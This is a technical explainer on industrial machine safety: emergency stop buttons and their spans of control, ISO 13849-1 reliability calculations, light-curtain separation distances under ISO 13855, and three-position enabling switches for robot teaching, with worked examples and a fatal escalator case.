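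The person who resets an emergency stop is often not the one who pressed the button and may not know why it was pressed. The operating instructions must therefore tell people to inspect the machine for the cause before they release the button, according to the text of the standard quoted in *ISO13850*, a guide from the switch manufacturer IDEC. Under Leuze's rules, a machine may start only after people have released and acknowledged every emergency stop device assigned to it, so if two workers have pressed different buttons, releasing one is not enough.

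Some emergency stop buttons can only be released with a key. ISO now advises against them, because a key left in the button can injure the hand of anyone who hits it in an emergency. IDEC recommends padlocks instead. Each worker who enters the danger zone hangs a personal padlock on the pressed button, and nobody can release the button until every padlock has been removed.

Padlocking the emergency stop button prevents a passer-by from releasing it, which removes one objection to relying on it during maintenance. The padlock is a sensible addition during set-up work, but a worker who removes a guard and reaches into the mechanism still needs lockout, because the energy supplies may still be connected and a fault between the button and the motor could restore motion. ISO requires only performance level c as a minimum for the parts between the button and the motor.

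### What each button stops

The span of control is the part of an installation that a given emergency stop device stops. By default it is the whole machine, so a person who cannot tell which section is causing the danger can press any emergency stop button.

ISO allows a designer to divide the installation if stopping all of it could create additional hazards or would affect production unnecessarily. The designer then has to consider:

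- what people can see from each device
- whether they would recognise a danger there by sight, sound or smell
- what the production process requires for safety
- who is exposed to the hazards, and what other hazards are close by.

Spans of control may overlap, and one span may cover several machines. Leuze recommends extending a button's span beyond its own machine where appropriate, for example to everything visible from the button. This fits how people behave, since someone who sees an accident ten metres away will run to the nearest red button without checking which machine it belongs to.

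When an installation is divided, people may again have to wonder whether they have the right button, which clause 4.1.1.6 is meant to prevent. ISO therefore requires that people can connect each device with the hazard it is for and see at the device what it stops. A note recommends showing this with a pictogram or through the device's location, so that nobody has to read text or know the installation beforehand. Pressing a button must not increase the risk in any span or prevent an emergency stop in another, and the instructions must describe the spans. Leuze regrets that the standard does not define what the marking should look like, so designers have to invent their own.

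### A packing line with three machines

In one example, a packer on a bottle-wrapping line groups bottles and folds plastic film around each group. A belt 2 m long carries the packs into a heat tunnel 4 m long, where the film shrinks tight. The packs then roll down an unpowered roller track, around a corner, to a robot that stacks them on pallets inside a fence. The packer and the tunnel stand side by side, but nobody at either can see the robot. Only someone at the corner can see all three machines.

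The packer produces 30 packs a minute and the belts run at 0.2 m/s, so the packs are 0.4 m apart.

If a single span of control covered the whole line, pressing the emergency stop at the robot would also stop the tunnel, leaving ten packs in the heat. The designer might divide the line as follows.

| Location of the button | What it stops | What continues |
|---|---|---|
| Packer and tunnel | Packer, both belts and the heaters | The robot, until it runs out of packs, and the tunnel's cooling fan |
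| Robot fence and gate | Robot and the short belt that feeds it | The packer and the tunnel, until the roller track fills up |
| Corner | All three machines | The cooling fan |

The packer and the tunnel share a span because each is visible from the other and the belt between them could drag a hand from one towards the other. The buttons at the corner belong to both spans.

The designer next checks whether pressing the emergency stop at the robot creates a hazard elsewhere. Packs keep arriving on the roller track, so the packer has to make a normal stop before the track is full. After the packer stops, 6 m of belt still carries 6 / 0.4 = 15 packs, which take 30 s to leave the tunnel. If each pack is 0.3 m long, they need 15 × 0.3 = 4.5 m of free track, so a sensor must stop the packer while at least that much is free. If the track is shorter than 4.5 m or the sensor fails, packs back up into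 the hot tunnel, and the designer needs a second sensor at the tunnel exit to switch off the heaters.

Leuze describes a central emergency stop controller. Each machine sends it a two-channel signal that drops to zero when somebody presses any of that machine's buttons. The controller determines which machines the press concerns and drops the signal on their inputs. A broken wire has the same effect as a press. On this line, the corner buttons need their own connection to the controller, because if they were wired as part of the robot, the controller could not distinguish a press at the corner from one at the fence. Each machine's output should also carry only the state of its own buttons, not whether the machine has stopped. Otherwise, after a press at the corner, each machine would signal a stop because the others had, and none of them could restart.

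Dividing the line into separate spans is probably not worth the trouble. The tunnel has its own emergency stop, so the designer must already make it safe to halt with packs inside. That hazard is therefore no reason to keep the tunnel running when somebody presses a button at the robot. Stopping the tunnel too loses only ten scorched packs and the time to reheat it. If the robot's buttons are used once a year, one span for the whole line is cheaper, and nobody can press the wrong button. If people press them every week, the designer should find out why before dividing the line.

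### Finding and recognising the button

The part a person presses has to be red, and any background has to be yellow as far as practicable. Under ISO's rules, neither should carry text or symbols. IDEC explains that workers in one plant may speak different languages and may hesitate if they cannot read a label. Even for those who can, recognising two colours is probably faster than reading. An arrow showing how to release the button should be nearly the same colour as the button, because some people would mistake a conspicuous arrow for an instruction on how to press it.

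Every operator control station needs an emergency stop device unless the risk assessment shows otherwise. Other likely places are entrances and exits, loading points and anywhere people have to intervene in the machine. A hand-operated device should be between 0.6 m and 1.7 m above the floor or platform.

ISO 13850 does not specify how far apart the devices may be, but some standards for particular machines do. Leuze cites the 2014 European standard for packaging machines, under which nobody should have to walk more than 5 m to a button, and a 2018 draft for conveyors, which allows up to 20 m on straight lines longer than 80 m. Walking those distances at 1.6 m/s takes about 3 s and 12.5 s. An emergency-stop pull cord along the conveyor eliminates most of the walk.

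An emergency stop cannot replace a guard, because people may not reach the button in time. Rollers with a surface speed of 0.5 m/s draw in an arm 0.7 m long in 1.4 s. By the same figures, a colleague who noticed immediately and had to walk 5 m to the button would be less than halfway there by then.

People also press emergency stops by accident, with an elbow or a trolley. Under the ISO standard, designers should prevent this mainly by placing the button away from traffic, then through its type, size or shape. A shroud, a raised collar around the button, is a last resort. Before the 2015 edition, according to IDEC, designers could not use one at all on machinery covered by the standard. A shroud must have no sharp edges and must not make the button harder to press. A collar so deep that only a fingertip can reach the button does make it harder to press, because a frightened person hits it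 with the palm or fist.

### Pendants whose button does nothing

An unplugged teach pendant still has its red button, so someone could press it in an emergency and nothing would happen. The 2006 edition of ISO 13850 only advised care to avoid such confusion. The standard now requires at least one emergency stop device to be permanently available on the machine itself if a control station is detachable or cableless. The designer must also use at least one of three measures against confusion: a button that lights up in colour only when it is active, a cover that hides an inactive button, or a proper place to store the pendant.

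Storage is the cheapest of these, but it works only if people put the pendant away. A light doesn't depend on that, but it can fail in two ways. It can be on when the button is dead, so that a person presses the button to no effect, or off when the button works, so that a person may not try it. *Use of illumination to differentiate between active and inactive emergency stop devices* (2019), from the German accident insurers' research institute IFA, analyses both faults. European test bodies regard the second as a minor hazard. IFA accepts that view only for a hand-held pendant that supplements fixed buttons, because its operator knows the device. On a stationary control panel, where people unfamiliar with the device may depend on the button, IFA wants the machine to monitor the light for both faults as reliably as it monitors the emergency stop itself.

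For the hand-held pendant, the monitoring of the second fault may be one performance level lower than the emergency stop, but not lower than c. This allowance therefore helps only if the emergency stop has level d or e. When the monitoring detects a faulty light, it must trigger the emergency stop.

IEC 60204-1 requires an active emergency stop button to be red whether or not its light is on. A button that looks grey until a lamp turns it red no longer meets this requirement if the lamp fails, so IFA classes the lamp as part of a safety function.

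Another solution is not to mark the stop button on a cableless controller as an emergency stop. According to an article in Hoist Magazine, the standards committees took this approach because the trained operator already knows which button to press. A bystander does not know whether a controller lying beside a crane is switched on, or even which crane it controls, and may lose time pressing its buttons. But without the marking, a bystander also won't recognise the button when it does work, so this approach is acceptable only if there is a fixed, clearly marked button nearby.

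Cableless control systems, which use radio or infrared links, have their own standard, IEC 62745 (IEC, 2017). Guidance from the Dutch industry association FME (2024) allows only one cableless device at a time to control a machine. It also requires an unambiguous display of the connection's state and forbids a cableless system from deactivating any other emergency stop. The automatic stop after a loss of contact protects people only while the pendant is in control of the machine. Once somebody has properly logged the pendant out, it triggers no automatic stop, and its emergency stop button has no effect.

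### Why robots now need a normal stop

The 2025 edition of the robot standard ISO 10218-1 has separate clauses for the emergency stop, the protective stop and the normal stop. The normal stop is partly meant to keep operators from using the emergency stop at the end of a shift. IBF Solutions points out that the European Machinery Directive already required a control for normal stopping.

Routine use of a category 0 emergency stop wears out the brakes, and if the arm swings off its path, someone may have to move it back by hand. The damage to people's habits is probably worse. If operators press the red button at the end of every shift, 250 times a year, a colleague gets used to finding it latched with nothing to inspect. After a real emergency, that colleague will very likely release the button as usual, without inspecting the machine.

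A normal stop reduces this misuse only if it is at least as convenient as the emergency stop. If it is three menus deep on a screen, or the robot takes a minute to respond to it, operators will keep using the emergency stop. The normal stop should be a physical button close to where operators stand at the end of the shift.

### The escalator at Davis station

All of these requirements concern a button that somebody has to press. Shortly before five in the morning on 27 February 2026, Steven McCluskey fell at the bottom of an escalator at Davis station near Boston. The steps caught his shirt, which tightened around his throat. Perez reports that riders passed him for more than twenty minutes, many of them on the adjacent stairs, and that two pulled at him briefly before moving on. About a dozen people walked past before one called the emergency number after about 18 minutes, according to Elevator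 World's *Fatal MBTA Escalator Accident Back in the News Amid Probe* (2026). A transit employee stopped the escalator at 5:21. McCluskey died ten days later.

The employee used the emergency stop button to stop the escalator, according to an NBC 10 Boston report relayed by Tyla. The escalator had a red button marked "STOP" at the top and another at the bottom. The transit authority stressed afterwards, in a statement quoted in The Nightly's *Escalator accident*, that anyone may press the button in an emergency. American escalators follow their own safety code, but in these respects the buttons would have met the main requirements of ISO 13850, apart from its advice against text. The video doesn't establish whether the passers-by overlooked the button, did not realise how serious the situation was or expected someone else to act.

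Escalators also show how hard it is to make pressing an emergency stop free of consequences. The stop takes effect at once and can throw other riders off balance. For ordinary halts, Washington's escalators had a "glide stop" that stopped them within 60 inches (about 1.5 m). From a typical speed of 0.5 m/s, that takes around 6 s at constant deceleration, and 1.5 m is a long way for a person whose collar is caught in the steps. Washington's transit authority did not publicise the emergency buttons at first because it feared that pranksters would make riders fall. Perez recounts that it ordered prominent signs only after an escalator had strangled a rider whose clothing was caught. London fines people who activate an emergency system "without reasonable cause". A fine is compatible with clause 4.1.1.6 because people still have to judge only whether there is an emergency, not what the stop will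 do.

After McCluskey's death, Boston's transit authority ran a campaign to remind riders of the buttons. The neighbouring City of Cambridge's *Escalator Safety* (2026) advises people to note where the buttons are as they approach an escalator. In July 2026 the same escalator at Davis station trapped a second person, and this time somebody stopped it within about two minutes. The campaign may have helped, but the person who pressed the button was also the rider directly ahead, according to WHDH's *New video shows escalator injury at Davis Square T station* (2026), and so was already at the bottom, close to the button. The trapped person escaped with a hand injury.

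Training does not guarantee that someone will press the button either. Airline pilots must break off a landing if the approach is unstable, but a Flight Safety Foundation study cited by Perez found that they do so in only about 3% of such approaches. For a machine that people use alone or among strangers, a designer should assume that nobody will press the button in time and look for a sensor that can detect a trapped person and stop the machine.

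## Calculating whether a stop is reliable and fast enough

A stop function can fail because the button does nothing or because the machine stops too late. Engineers use ISO 13849-1, the control-system standard, to estimate the risk that the button does nothing. For light curtains and similar safeguards, they use ISO 13855 to calculate how far the safeguard must be from the hazard.

### Performance levels as failure rates

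Each performance level (PL) stands for a range of PFH, the average frequency of dangerous failures per hour. A failure is dangerous if it would keep the safety function from working when needed, so a broken wire that stops the machine doesn't count. Older texts write PFHD and call it a probability, but the new name changes nothing technically, according to *Vierte Ausgabe der DIN EN ISO 13849-1* (2023), a summary of the current edition by DGUV, the German accident insurers' association.

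The last column of this table applies the ranges to 10,000 machines that each run 4,000 hours a year, or 40 million hours in total.

| Level | PFH | Dangerous failures per year in the fleet |
|---|---|---|
| PL c | 10⁻⁶ to below 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 40 to 120 |
| PL d | 10⁻⁷ to below 10⁻⁶ | 4 to 40 |
| PL e | Below 10⁻⁷ | Fewer than 4 |

At 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour, the boundary between performance levels c and d, a single machine has about one dangerous failure in 250 years of use. At the same rate, the fleet, which runs 40,000,000 hours a year, has 40,000,000 × 10⁻⁶ = 40 dangerous failures a year.

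How many injuries these 40 failures a year cause depends largely on how long each one stays hidden. If each machine has one emergency a year on average and nobody tests the button in between, nearly every failure is discovered in an emergency, and about 40 people a year press a dead button. If operators test the button once a month, a failure stays hidden for about two weeks on average, and only about two people a year press a dead button in an emergency.

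ISO 13849-1 formally covers only safety functions needed more than once a year. The emergency stop on a well-guarded machine may go unused for more than a year, but the robot standard still grades it by the same method.

### From components to a grade

Nobody can measure such low rates on a test bench. To show with 95% confidence that a PFH is below 10⁻⁶, a machine would have to run for about three million hours, or 340 years, without a dangerous failure. Designers therefore calculate the PFH from the structure of the circuit, the reliability of its parts, how well it monitors itself and how well it is protected against failures that disable both halves at once.

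The structure determines the architecture category, which is unrelated to the stop category.

| Architecture category | Structure | What a single fault can do |
|---|---|---|
| B | One channel | Disable the safety function |
| 1 | One channel of well-tried components | The same, but less often |
| 2 | One channel with automatic tests | Disable the function until the next test |
| 3 | Two channels | Not disable the function, though undetected faults can add up |
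| 4 | Two channels with better monitoring | Not disable the function, even if undetected faults add up |

A channel is a path from the input to the output, for example from one contact in the button to one contactor. Category 2 reaches PL d at most, according to *SISTEMA 3.0*, IFA's guide to its calculation software. Category 2 tests must run at least 100 times as often as the machine needs the function, or run when the function is needed and fast enough to prevent harm.

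The mean time to dangerous failure (MTTFD) describes the reliability of one channel. It is not a lifetime. An MTTFD of 100 years means that about 1% of such channels fail dangerously each year. For parts that wear out, designers start from the B10D value, the number of operations after which 10% of the parts have failed dangerously. Suppose a contactor has a B10D of one million and opens 20 times an hour because it also serves the gate. At 4,000 hours a year, that makes 80,000 operations, so

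MTTFD = B10D / (0.1 × operations per year) = 1,000,000 / 8,000 = 125 years.

The contactor will be unusable long before then. It reaches a million operations after 12.5 years. The calculation assumes a machine life of 20 years, so the instructions should tell the owner to replace the contactor after 12.5 years.

Diagnostic coverage (DC) is the share of dangerous failures that the monitoring detects, weighted by how often they occur. Under the standard, DC is low from 60%, medium from 90% and high from 99%. Designers fill in a checklist for common-cause failures, which disable both channels together, and need at least 65 points out of 100.

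For example, a channel with an MTTFD of 100 years has a dangerous failure rate λ of 1 / (100 × 8,760 h) ≈ 1.14 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, which falls in PL c. Better parts don't raise the level, because the standard credits a channel with at most 100 years (2,500 in Category 4). To reach PL d, the designer has to add automatic tests or a second channel.

With two such channels, a diagnostic coverage of 99% and a machine that runs around the clock for 20 years, both channels fail independently at a rate of roughly

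λ² × (1 − DC) × T = (1.14 × 10⁻⁶)² × 0.01 × 175,200 ≈ 2.3 × 10⁻⁹ per hour.

Without monitoring, the result would be a hundred times higher, because a failed channel could go unnoticed for years until the other one failed too. Even with monitoring, if 2% of failures affect both channels at once, they add 0.02 × 1.14 × 10⁻⁶ ≈ 2.3 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, ten times as much as the independent failures. The circuit still meets PL e at that share, but at 10% the total rises to about 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ per hour and the circuit drops to PL d. A second channel therefore helps much less if it shares a power supply or an overheated cabinet with the first.

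*Functional safety of machine controls* (Hauke, Schaefer and colleagues, 2019) contains worked examples of circuits for every level from a to e. It follows the 2015 edition of the standard, but IFA confirms that the 2023 revision did not change the simplified calculation method.

PFH only covers random hardware failures. A programming error is in every copy of the software from the first day, so no failure rate describes it. The standard relies on a safety plan, reviews and tests during development to deal with such errors. DGUV points out that the standard's software clause has no specific requirements for software that uses artificial intelligence.

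### Adding up an emergency stop

The Siemens emergency stop circuit that Ding and colleagues compared with their humanoid cell has a Category 4 architecture with three subsystems: an emergency stop button, a safety controller and a pair of contactors. The stop fails if any one of them fails dangerously, so the designer adds their PFH values.

| Subsystem | PFH | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
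| Detection (the button) | 9.06 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 12% |
| Evaluation (the safety controller with its input and output modules) | 5.00 × 10⁻⁹ | 68% |
| Reaction (the two contactors) | 1.45 × 10⁻⁹ | 20% |
| Total | 7.36 × 10⁻⁹ | 100% |

The total is below 10⁻⁷ and all three subsystems have level e, so the circuit reaches PL e. A combination cannot have a higher level than its weakest subsystem. Across the fleet of 10,000 machines, the circuit would fail dangerously about once every three and a half years. If the designer replaced the two contactors with a single unmonitored one at 1.14 × 10⁻⁶, the total would be 1.15 × 10⁻⁶ and the level would be c. More than 99% of the failures would come from that one part, so a better controller would make no noticeable difference.

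These figures are less precise than their decimal places suggest. The button's 9.06 × 10⁻¹⁰ is the lowest value in the standard's table for Category 4. For the contactors, Ding and colleagues also give 7.30 × 10⁻⁹ under IEC 62061, the IEC's parallel standard, which is five times the ISO figure. The gap probably comes from different assumptions about common-cause failures, which the IEC calculation takes to be 10% of all failures and the ISO table 2%. The circuit reaches the top level either way, but a designer whose result is just inside a band should check which assumption put it there.

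### Why the emergency stop may have a lower level

The 2025 robot standard defaults to performance level c for the emergency stop but d for the protective stop and the enabling function, probably because of the risk graph in ISO 13849-1. The designer uses the graph to rate how severe the injury would be, how often or how long people are exposed to the hazard, and whether they could avoid it. If the injury would be serious but people have some chance of avoiding it, rare exposure leads to level c, and frequent or long exposure leads to level d.

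People depend on the gate switch every time they enter the cell, but on the emergency stop only after something else has gone wrong. If the gate's protective stop fails and somebody opens the gate every half hour, a person will walk in on a moving robot within half an hour. All 40 failures a year in the fleet would expose someone, compared with about two for an emergency stop that operators test monthly. A technician teaching the robot relies on her enabling device the whole time she is inside the fence, and if it has failed, a single unexpected move is enough to hurt her. The same graph would also lead to d or e for the emergency stop if people relied on it that often.

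The 2011 edition required PL d and Category 3 for all safety functions, as IBF Solutions explains. Few designers will save much by building the emergency stop to PL c, because it usually shares its controller and drives with the protective stop, and those must meet PL d anyway. The lower default mainly affects the button and its wiring.

Category 3 may also become less common. According to *The new robotics standard ISO 10218* (2024), an interview that the automation company KEBA published before the standard appeared, the revision lets designers omit Category 3 if the PFH is below 4.43 × 10⁻⁷. KEBA's specialists wondered whether this would lead to single-channel robot controls. An untested single channel can't meet that limit, as calculated above, but one with good automatic tests might.

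### Contacts that open and faults that hide

An emergency stop button normally has two contacts that are closed while the machine runs. Each contact feeds its own channel, and pressing the button opens both contacts.

Direct opening action, also called positive opening, forces welded contacts open, but it doesn't help if the contact block has come off the back of the button. Pressing the button then leaves the contacts closed. If both contacts are in the same block, both channels fail together. Some manufacturers therefore add a contact that opens when the block comes loose.

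A short circuit between the wires can also bridge an open contact. Many safety controllers check for this by sending brief test pulses through each contact at different times. If a pulse from one circuit appears in the other, the controller stops the machine before anyone needs to press the button.

Designers sometimes leave a fault out of the calculation because they argue it is too unlikely to count. This is called fault exclusion, and it is often based on direct opening. Since 2023, designers may no longer claim PL e on fault exclusion alone, and IFA's software lowers a subsystem with such an exclusion to PL d unless the user overrides it. PL d is still enough for an emergency stop that needs PL c.

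For Categories 2, 3 and 4, validation includes fault injection, which means deliberately causing faults and observing the reaction. On the Siemens circuit, a tester could hold one contactor closed and press the button. The other contactor should still stop the machine, and the controller should then prevent a restart. The tester could also disconnect an input, short two wires together and halt the controller, restoring the circuit after each test.

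Wen and Tan (2026) tested a prototype this way in *An ISO 13849 compatible Emergency Stop System*, a master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology with the Volvo Group. They built it for autonomous vehicles on closed sites such as ports and mines. Its two channels run on different processors within one chip. Each channel reads the button, independently determines whether to stop, and every 5 ms sends the other a short status message containing a counter and a checksum. If the channels disagree for 30 ms, they enter an error state that only a manual reset can end. A separate timer restarts a channel if its program hangs for 50 ms.

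Wen and Tan disconnected each input of one channel in turn and used software commands to make each half of that channel report itself as unhealthy. The other channel detected the discrepancy in all four cases, and swapping the channels gave equivalent results. They also falsified the checksum that protects the program memory, and the prototype detected that too.

Most of the software commands set the fault flag directly, so those tests show that the prototype reacts to the flag, but not that its self-tests would set it if the processor were damaged. Comparing the channels also can't reveal a fault that affects both in the same way, or one that occurs after the decision to stop, as Wen and Tan acknowledge.

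They claim PL d, based on Category 3, an MTTFD capped at 100 years, medium diagnostic coverage and 80 points for common causes. The claim is weaker than it looks:

- 25 of the 80 points are for resistance to electromagnetic interference, which they did not test. Without them the score is 55, below the required 65.
- They credit the outputs with 99% coverage, although the prototype only lights indicator lamps and doesn't check whether an output has switched. With no coverage for the outputs, the average falls from 96% to 63% in one channel and from 93% to 60% in the other.
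- The MTTFD counts only the chip, not the button, the wiring or whatever would eventually apply the brakes.

In the output logic, each channel has one signal that requests a stop and another that reports the channel as healthy. Both signals are off in the error state, so a channel that detects an internal fault while the vehicle is already stopped withdraws its stop request. A brake controller that responded only to the request could then let the vehicle move again. The controller must permit motion only when there is no request and the channel is healthy, and a test with real brakes should include a channel fault while the vehicle is stopped.

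### From stopping time to distance

The 2023 edition of ISO 13849-1 requires designers to specify, for each safety function, the time allowed between the demand and the safe state. For a light curtain, ISO 13855 turns that time into a distance. The 2024 edition uses the formula

S = (K × T) + D_DS + Z.

S is the separation distance between the curtain and the hazard, and K is the person's approach speed. Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards* gives K as 2,000 mm/s for a reaching arm and 1,600 mm/s for walking. T is the total time from the interruption of the curtain to standstill. D_DS is the furthest a person can reach over, through or under the curtain before it responds. Z allows for other factors, such as measurement errors and brake wear.

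Older calculations, including the one by Ding and colleagues, use S = K × T + C, without a separate allowance Z.

Suppose an operator loads parts into a robot cell through an opening with a light curtain. The curtain and the safety controller need 0.06 s to respond, the robot needs 0.22 s to stop, and the designer adds a tolerance of 0.02 s, so T is 0.30 s. The curtain detects objects of 30 mm or more, so its resolution d is 30 mm. For d up to 40 mm, the reach through the curtain is 8 × (d − 14), or 128 mm here. The curtain is tall enough that reaching over or under it adds no more than 128 mm, and the designer sets Z at 50 mm.

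The calculation starts with the speed of an arm:

S = (2,000 × 0.30) + 128 + 50 = 778 mm.

Because the result is above 500 mm, the designer may repeat it with walking speed, as long as the final distance is at least 500 mm:

S = (1,600 × 0.30) + 128 + 50 = 658 mm.

The curtain has to be at least 658 mm from the nearest point the robot can reach.

A finer curtain can save more space than a faster controller, because even eliminating the controller's delay would reduce S by less than 100 mm. At a resolution of 14 mm, nobody can reach through undetected, and S falls to 530 mm. At 55 mm a forearm fits through, which adds 388 mm according to DGUV's *3D detection zone* (2026), and S rises to 918 mm. At 70 mm the allowance for an outstretched arm is 850 mm, and S becomes 1,380 mm.

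A light curtain is the wrong safeguard for machines that stop slowly. The lathe spindle that brakes in 3.1 s would need a curtain about 5 m away, before any allowances. A guard that stays locked until the spindle stops takes up far less room.

Designers of new machines can measure or calculate T. If they measure it, they use the longest of ten results, and the robot should be moving at its highest speed with its heaviest load. Measurements on a new machine don't show how it will stop with worn brakes, so the owner should repeat them during the machine's life.

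The measured stopping time can also depend on braking that isn't reliable enough. Suppose the robot's motors brake it to a stop in 0.22 s, but only the drive's ordinary software controls that braking. If the motor braking fails, the mechanical brakes take 0.52 s. The extra 0.30 s adds 480 mm to the required distance, so the curtain should have been 1,138 mm away. The designer should use the longer time unless the motor braking has the performance level that the protective stop requires.

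The formula so far assumes that the hazard stays in place. If a mobile robot is approaching the person, the 2024 edition adds the distance the robot covers before it stops. Suppose the robot travels at 1,000 mm/s, keeps that speed for 0.1 s and then brakes evenly to a stop in 0.2 s. It covers 100 mm before braking and another 100 mm while braking, so S grows by 200 mm. The humanoid in its cell needs the same kind of allowance, because it can walk towards the curtain.

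The new edition also affects which equipment designers can choose. Markus Erdorf of Leuze explains in *New guidelines for safer sensor positioning* (Controls, Drives & Automation, 2025) that two-beam light grids no longer suffice for keeping people out of an area. The lowest beam may normally be at most 200 mm above the floor, the highest must be at 900 mm, and neighbouring beams may be no more than 400 mm apart. Two beams would leave a gap of 700 mm, so a grid needs at least three.

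Designers now have to calculate the distance to reset buttons as well. The previous edition only said that nobody should be able to reach the button from the danger zone, so people could disagree about how far a person can stretch. Someone who can reach the button from inside the cell can reset the safeguard while still in the robot's path.

ISO 13855 excludes falling loads and ejected parts from its scope, so a light curtain at the calculated distance doesn't protect anyone from a workpiece that flies out of a gripper. The new edition was not listed under the EU Machinery Directive in August 2026, according to IBF Solutions' *New edition of standards for safeguards*. Erdorf advises manufacturers to apply it anyway, because under the Directive they are expected to follow the state of the art.

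## Specifying and using a three-position enabling device

A light curtain at the calculated distance protects only people who stay behind it. A technician teaching a welding robot has to stand much closer to see the tip of the torch, and opening the gate no longer stops the arm. She instead holds a three-position enabling device, a switch that lets the robot move only while she grips it neither too loosely nor too tightly.

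### The three positions

The current standard for the switch is IEC 60947-5-8, *Low-voltage switchgear and controlgear* (2020). It numbers the three positions by how far the person has pressed. In position 1, nobody is pressing the switch and its enabling contacts are open. Light pressure moves it to position 2 and closes the contacts. Harder pressure moves it to position 3 and opens them again. The machine can run only while the contacts are closed.

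If the technician lets go from position 2, the switch returns to position 1 and the contacts open. If she lets go from position 3, the switch passes back through position 2, but the contacts must stay open all the way to position 1. She can permit motion again only after the switch has reached position 1, by pressing it lightly.

This rule keeps the robot from moving again when a frightened operator relaxes her grip. Suppose the arm swings at her and she clenches her fist, which stops the robot. A second later she relaxes, and the button passes back through the middle position while her other thumb is still on the key that moves the arm. If the contacts closed again there, the robot would continue the movement that frightened her. A switch can prevent this with a catch that disconnects the button from the contacts in position 3 and reconnects them only when the button is fully out.

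The IEC also limits the force needed to hold the switch in the middle position to 10 N for a switch worked by a finger, 20 N (roughly the weight of 2 kg) by a hand and 25 N by a foot. Squeezing it into position 3 has to take at least twice the force needed to close the contacts or to hold them closed, whichever is larger, so that the operator doesn't stop the robot every time she shifts her grip. A switch that takes 12 N to close and 9 N to hold therefore needs a squeeze of at least 24 N.

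The same clause sets no maximum for the squeezing force. The manufacturer only has to state the force, and the buyer should compare it with the grip strength of the weakest person who will use the switch, wearing work gloves. The switch must also be rated for at least 150 N, presumably so that a panicked grip doesn't break it.

Two optional features make the switch easier to hold. The contacts can open at a shallower point on release than where they closed when pressed, so the machine doesn't stop if the operator's grip loosens slightly. The force needed to press the switch can also dip as the contacts change over, which lets the operator feel which position the switch is in.

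The part the operator presses must not be red, so that nobody mistakes it for an emergency stop. A bystander who pressed it lightly in an emergency would permit motion instead of stopping it.

### Contacts that fail to open

Direct opening action lets the force of a hand separate welded contacts. In an enabling switch, this can work when the technician squeezes the switch into position 3. When she lets go, a spring has to open the contacts instead, and it may be too weak to break a weld. A buyer should therefore assume that a data sheet's claim of direct opening covers only the squeeze, unless the manufacturer also claims it for the release.

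A second contact protects the release, as in an emergency stop button. A switch catalogue on ManualsLib, a website that collects product manuals, shows a circuit in which a safety relay module compares the two enabling contacts. If one is closed and the other open, the module treats this as a fault and prevents a restart. If one contact welds shut, the robot still stops the next time the operator lets go, and the module detects the weld.

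IDEC explains in *What is a 3-position enabling switch?* that the enabling system must be as reliable as the gate interlock because it takes the interlock's place, which is consistent with the default of PL d. The 2020 edition of the switch standard added a procedure for determining the reliability data for the calculation. If technicians press a switch 60 times an hour for 200 hours a year, it goes through 12,000 operations a year. With a B10D of 100,000 operations, its MTTFD is 100,000 / (0.1 × 12,000) ≈ 83 years, and it is due for replacement after about 8 years. A plant that changes its products every week could reach that date in half the time.

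### From two positions to three

OSHA's *Guidelines for Robotics Safety* (1987) show how people taught robots before enabling devices became standard. They take their recommended speed limit of 10 inches per second (about 250 mm/s) from the first American robot standard, R15.06 of 1986. The pendant had to have an emergency stop, but the guidelines mention no enabling device.

An operator holds down an enabling switch to permit motion, and the robot stops when she lets go, so she doesn't have to find the emergency stop button when startled. A two-position switch works well if she faints, trips or drops the pendant, but not if she clenches her hand, because pressing it firmly keeps it on.

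R15.06 later required a three-position switch on the pendant. A note in the standard, reproduced by ManualsLib, explains that tests had shown a person's reaction to an emergency "may be to release an object, or hold on tighter". IDEC points out that nobody can predict which reaction a startled person will have, so the switch has to stop the machine for both. The note in R15.06 also says designers should consider the strain of holding the device for a long time.

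International standards followed over the next few years. BSI (2004), a British draft for comment whose contents match those of ISO 10218-1, already had an annex on how three-position devices work. The first edition of IEC 60947-5-8, published in 2006, described the switches as components of the enabling devices in clause 10.9 of IEC 60204-1. The 2020 edition removed that restriction, as the IEC's marked-up comparison of the two editions shows. It also added drawings of hoist controllers, joysticks, pedals and hand-held machines that use these switches.

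Clause 10.9 of IEC 60204-1 still describes both two-position and three-position enabling switches, and requires that only one position of either type permits operation. The choice is narrower for robots, because ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025) lists the 2020 edition of IEC 60947-5-8 among its normative references, and that edition excludes enabling switches without a third position. On other machines, a two-position switch may be acceptable if the person stands well away from the hazard. If the person is close to the hazard, the money saved by choosing a two-position switch is hard to justify.

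### Permission and command

The IEC defines an enabling device as a manual control that is used together with a start control and allows the machine to operate while a person keeps it actuated. The device never commands motion itself, so the command has to come from another control, such as a key on the pendant for each direction of movement.

| Enabling switch | Motion key | Robot |
|---|---|---|
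| Released | Pressed | Stays at rest |
| Middle position | Not pressed | Stays at rest, ready to move |
| Middle position | Pressed | Moves |
| Squeezed | Pressed | Stops |

Separating the two controls helps when one of them fails. If the motion key sticks, the arm keeps moving after the technician lifts her thumb, but it stops when she releases the enabling device. Because the enabling device provides the safety function, the motion key can be an ordinary key.

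A stuck motion key also causes a problem that the table doesn't show. If the key is already down when the technician closes her hand on the enabling device, a simple circuit would start the arm at once, making the enabling device the start control. The controller should ignore any motion key pressed before the enabling device reached its middle position.

People often confuse an enabling device with two other controls that a person must also keep pressing. One is the *hold-to-run* control, which Axelent, a manufacturer of machine guards, describes as a physical or on-screen button that starts a movement and keeps it going for as long as somebody presses it. The button itself commands the movement. Letting go stops the machine, but a frightened person who presses harder keeps it running.

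A *two-hand control*, specified in ISO 13851, requires the operator to push two separate buttons at the same time. This keeps both hands away from the hazard, for example while a press closes. It can tolerate a clenched hand because that hand is on a button and not in the press. It protects only the operator, and it is of little use to someone who has to walk around a robot with a pendant.

ISO 12100-2, a 2003 standard that has since become part of ISO 12100, accepted any of these three controls for running a machine with its guard open. For a robot in teach mode, DGUV's *Industrial robots* requires two of them together, an enabling switch and a hold-to-run control. The technician holds the enabling switch in its middle position with one hand and holds down a motion key with the other, and the arm stops if she releases either one.

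### A teaching session from start to finish

The session begins outside the fence, at the mode selector. The technician turns the key from automatic to manual reduced speed, the formal name for teach mode, and takes the key with her. According to the American National Standards Institute's article *ISO 10218-1:2025*, the selector must be lockable in each position, and each position may allow only one mode. An access code can replace the key, but a key is better in one respect, since several colleagues may know the code and only she can use the key while it is in her pocket.

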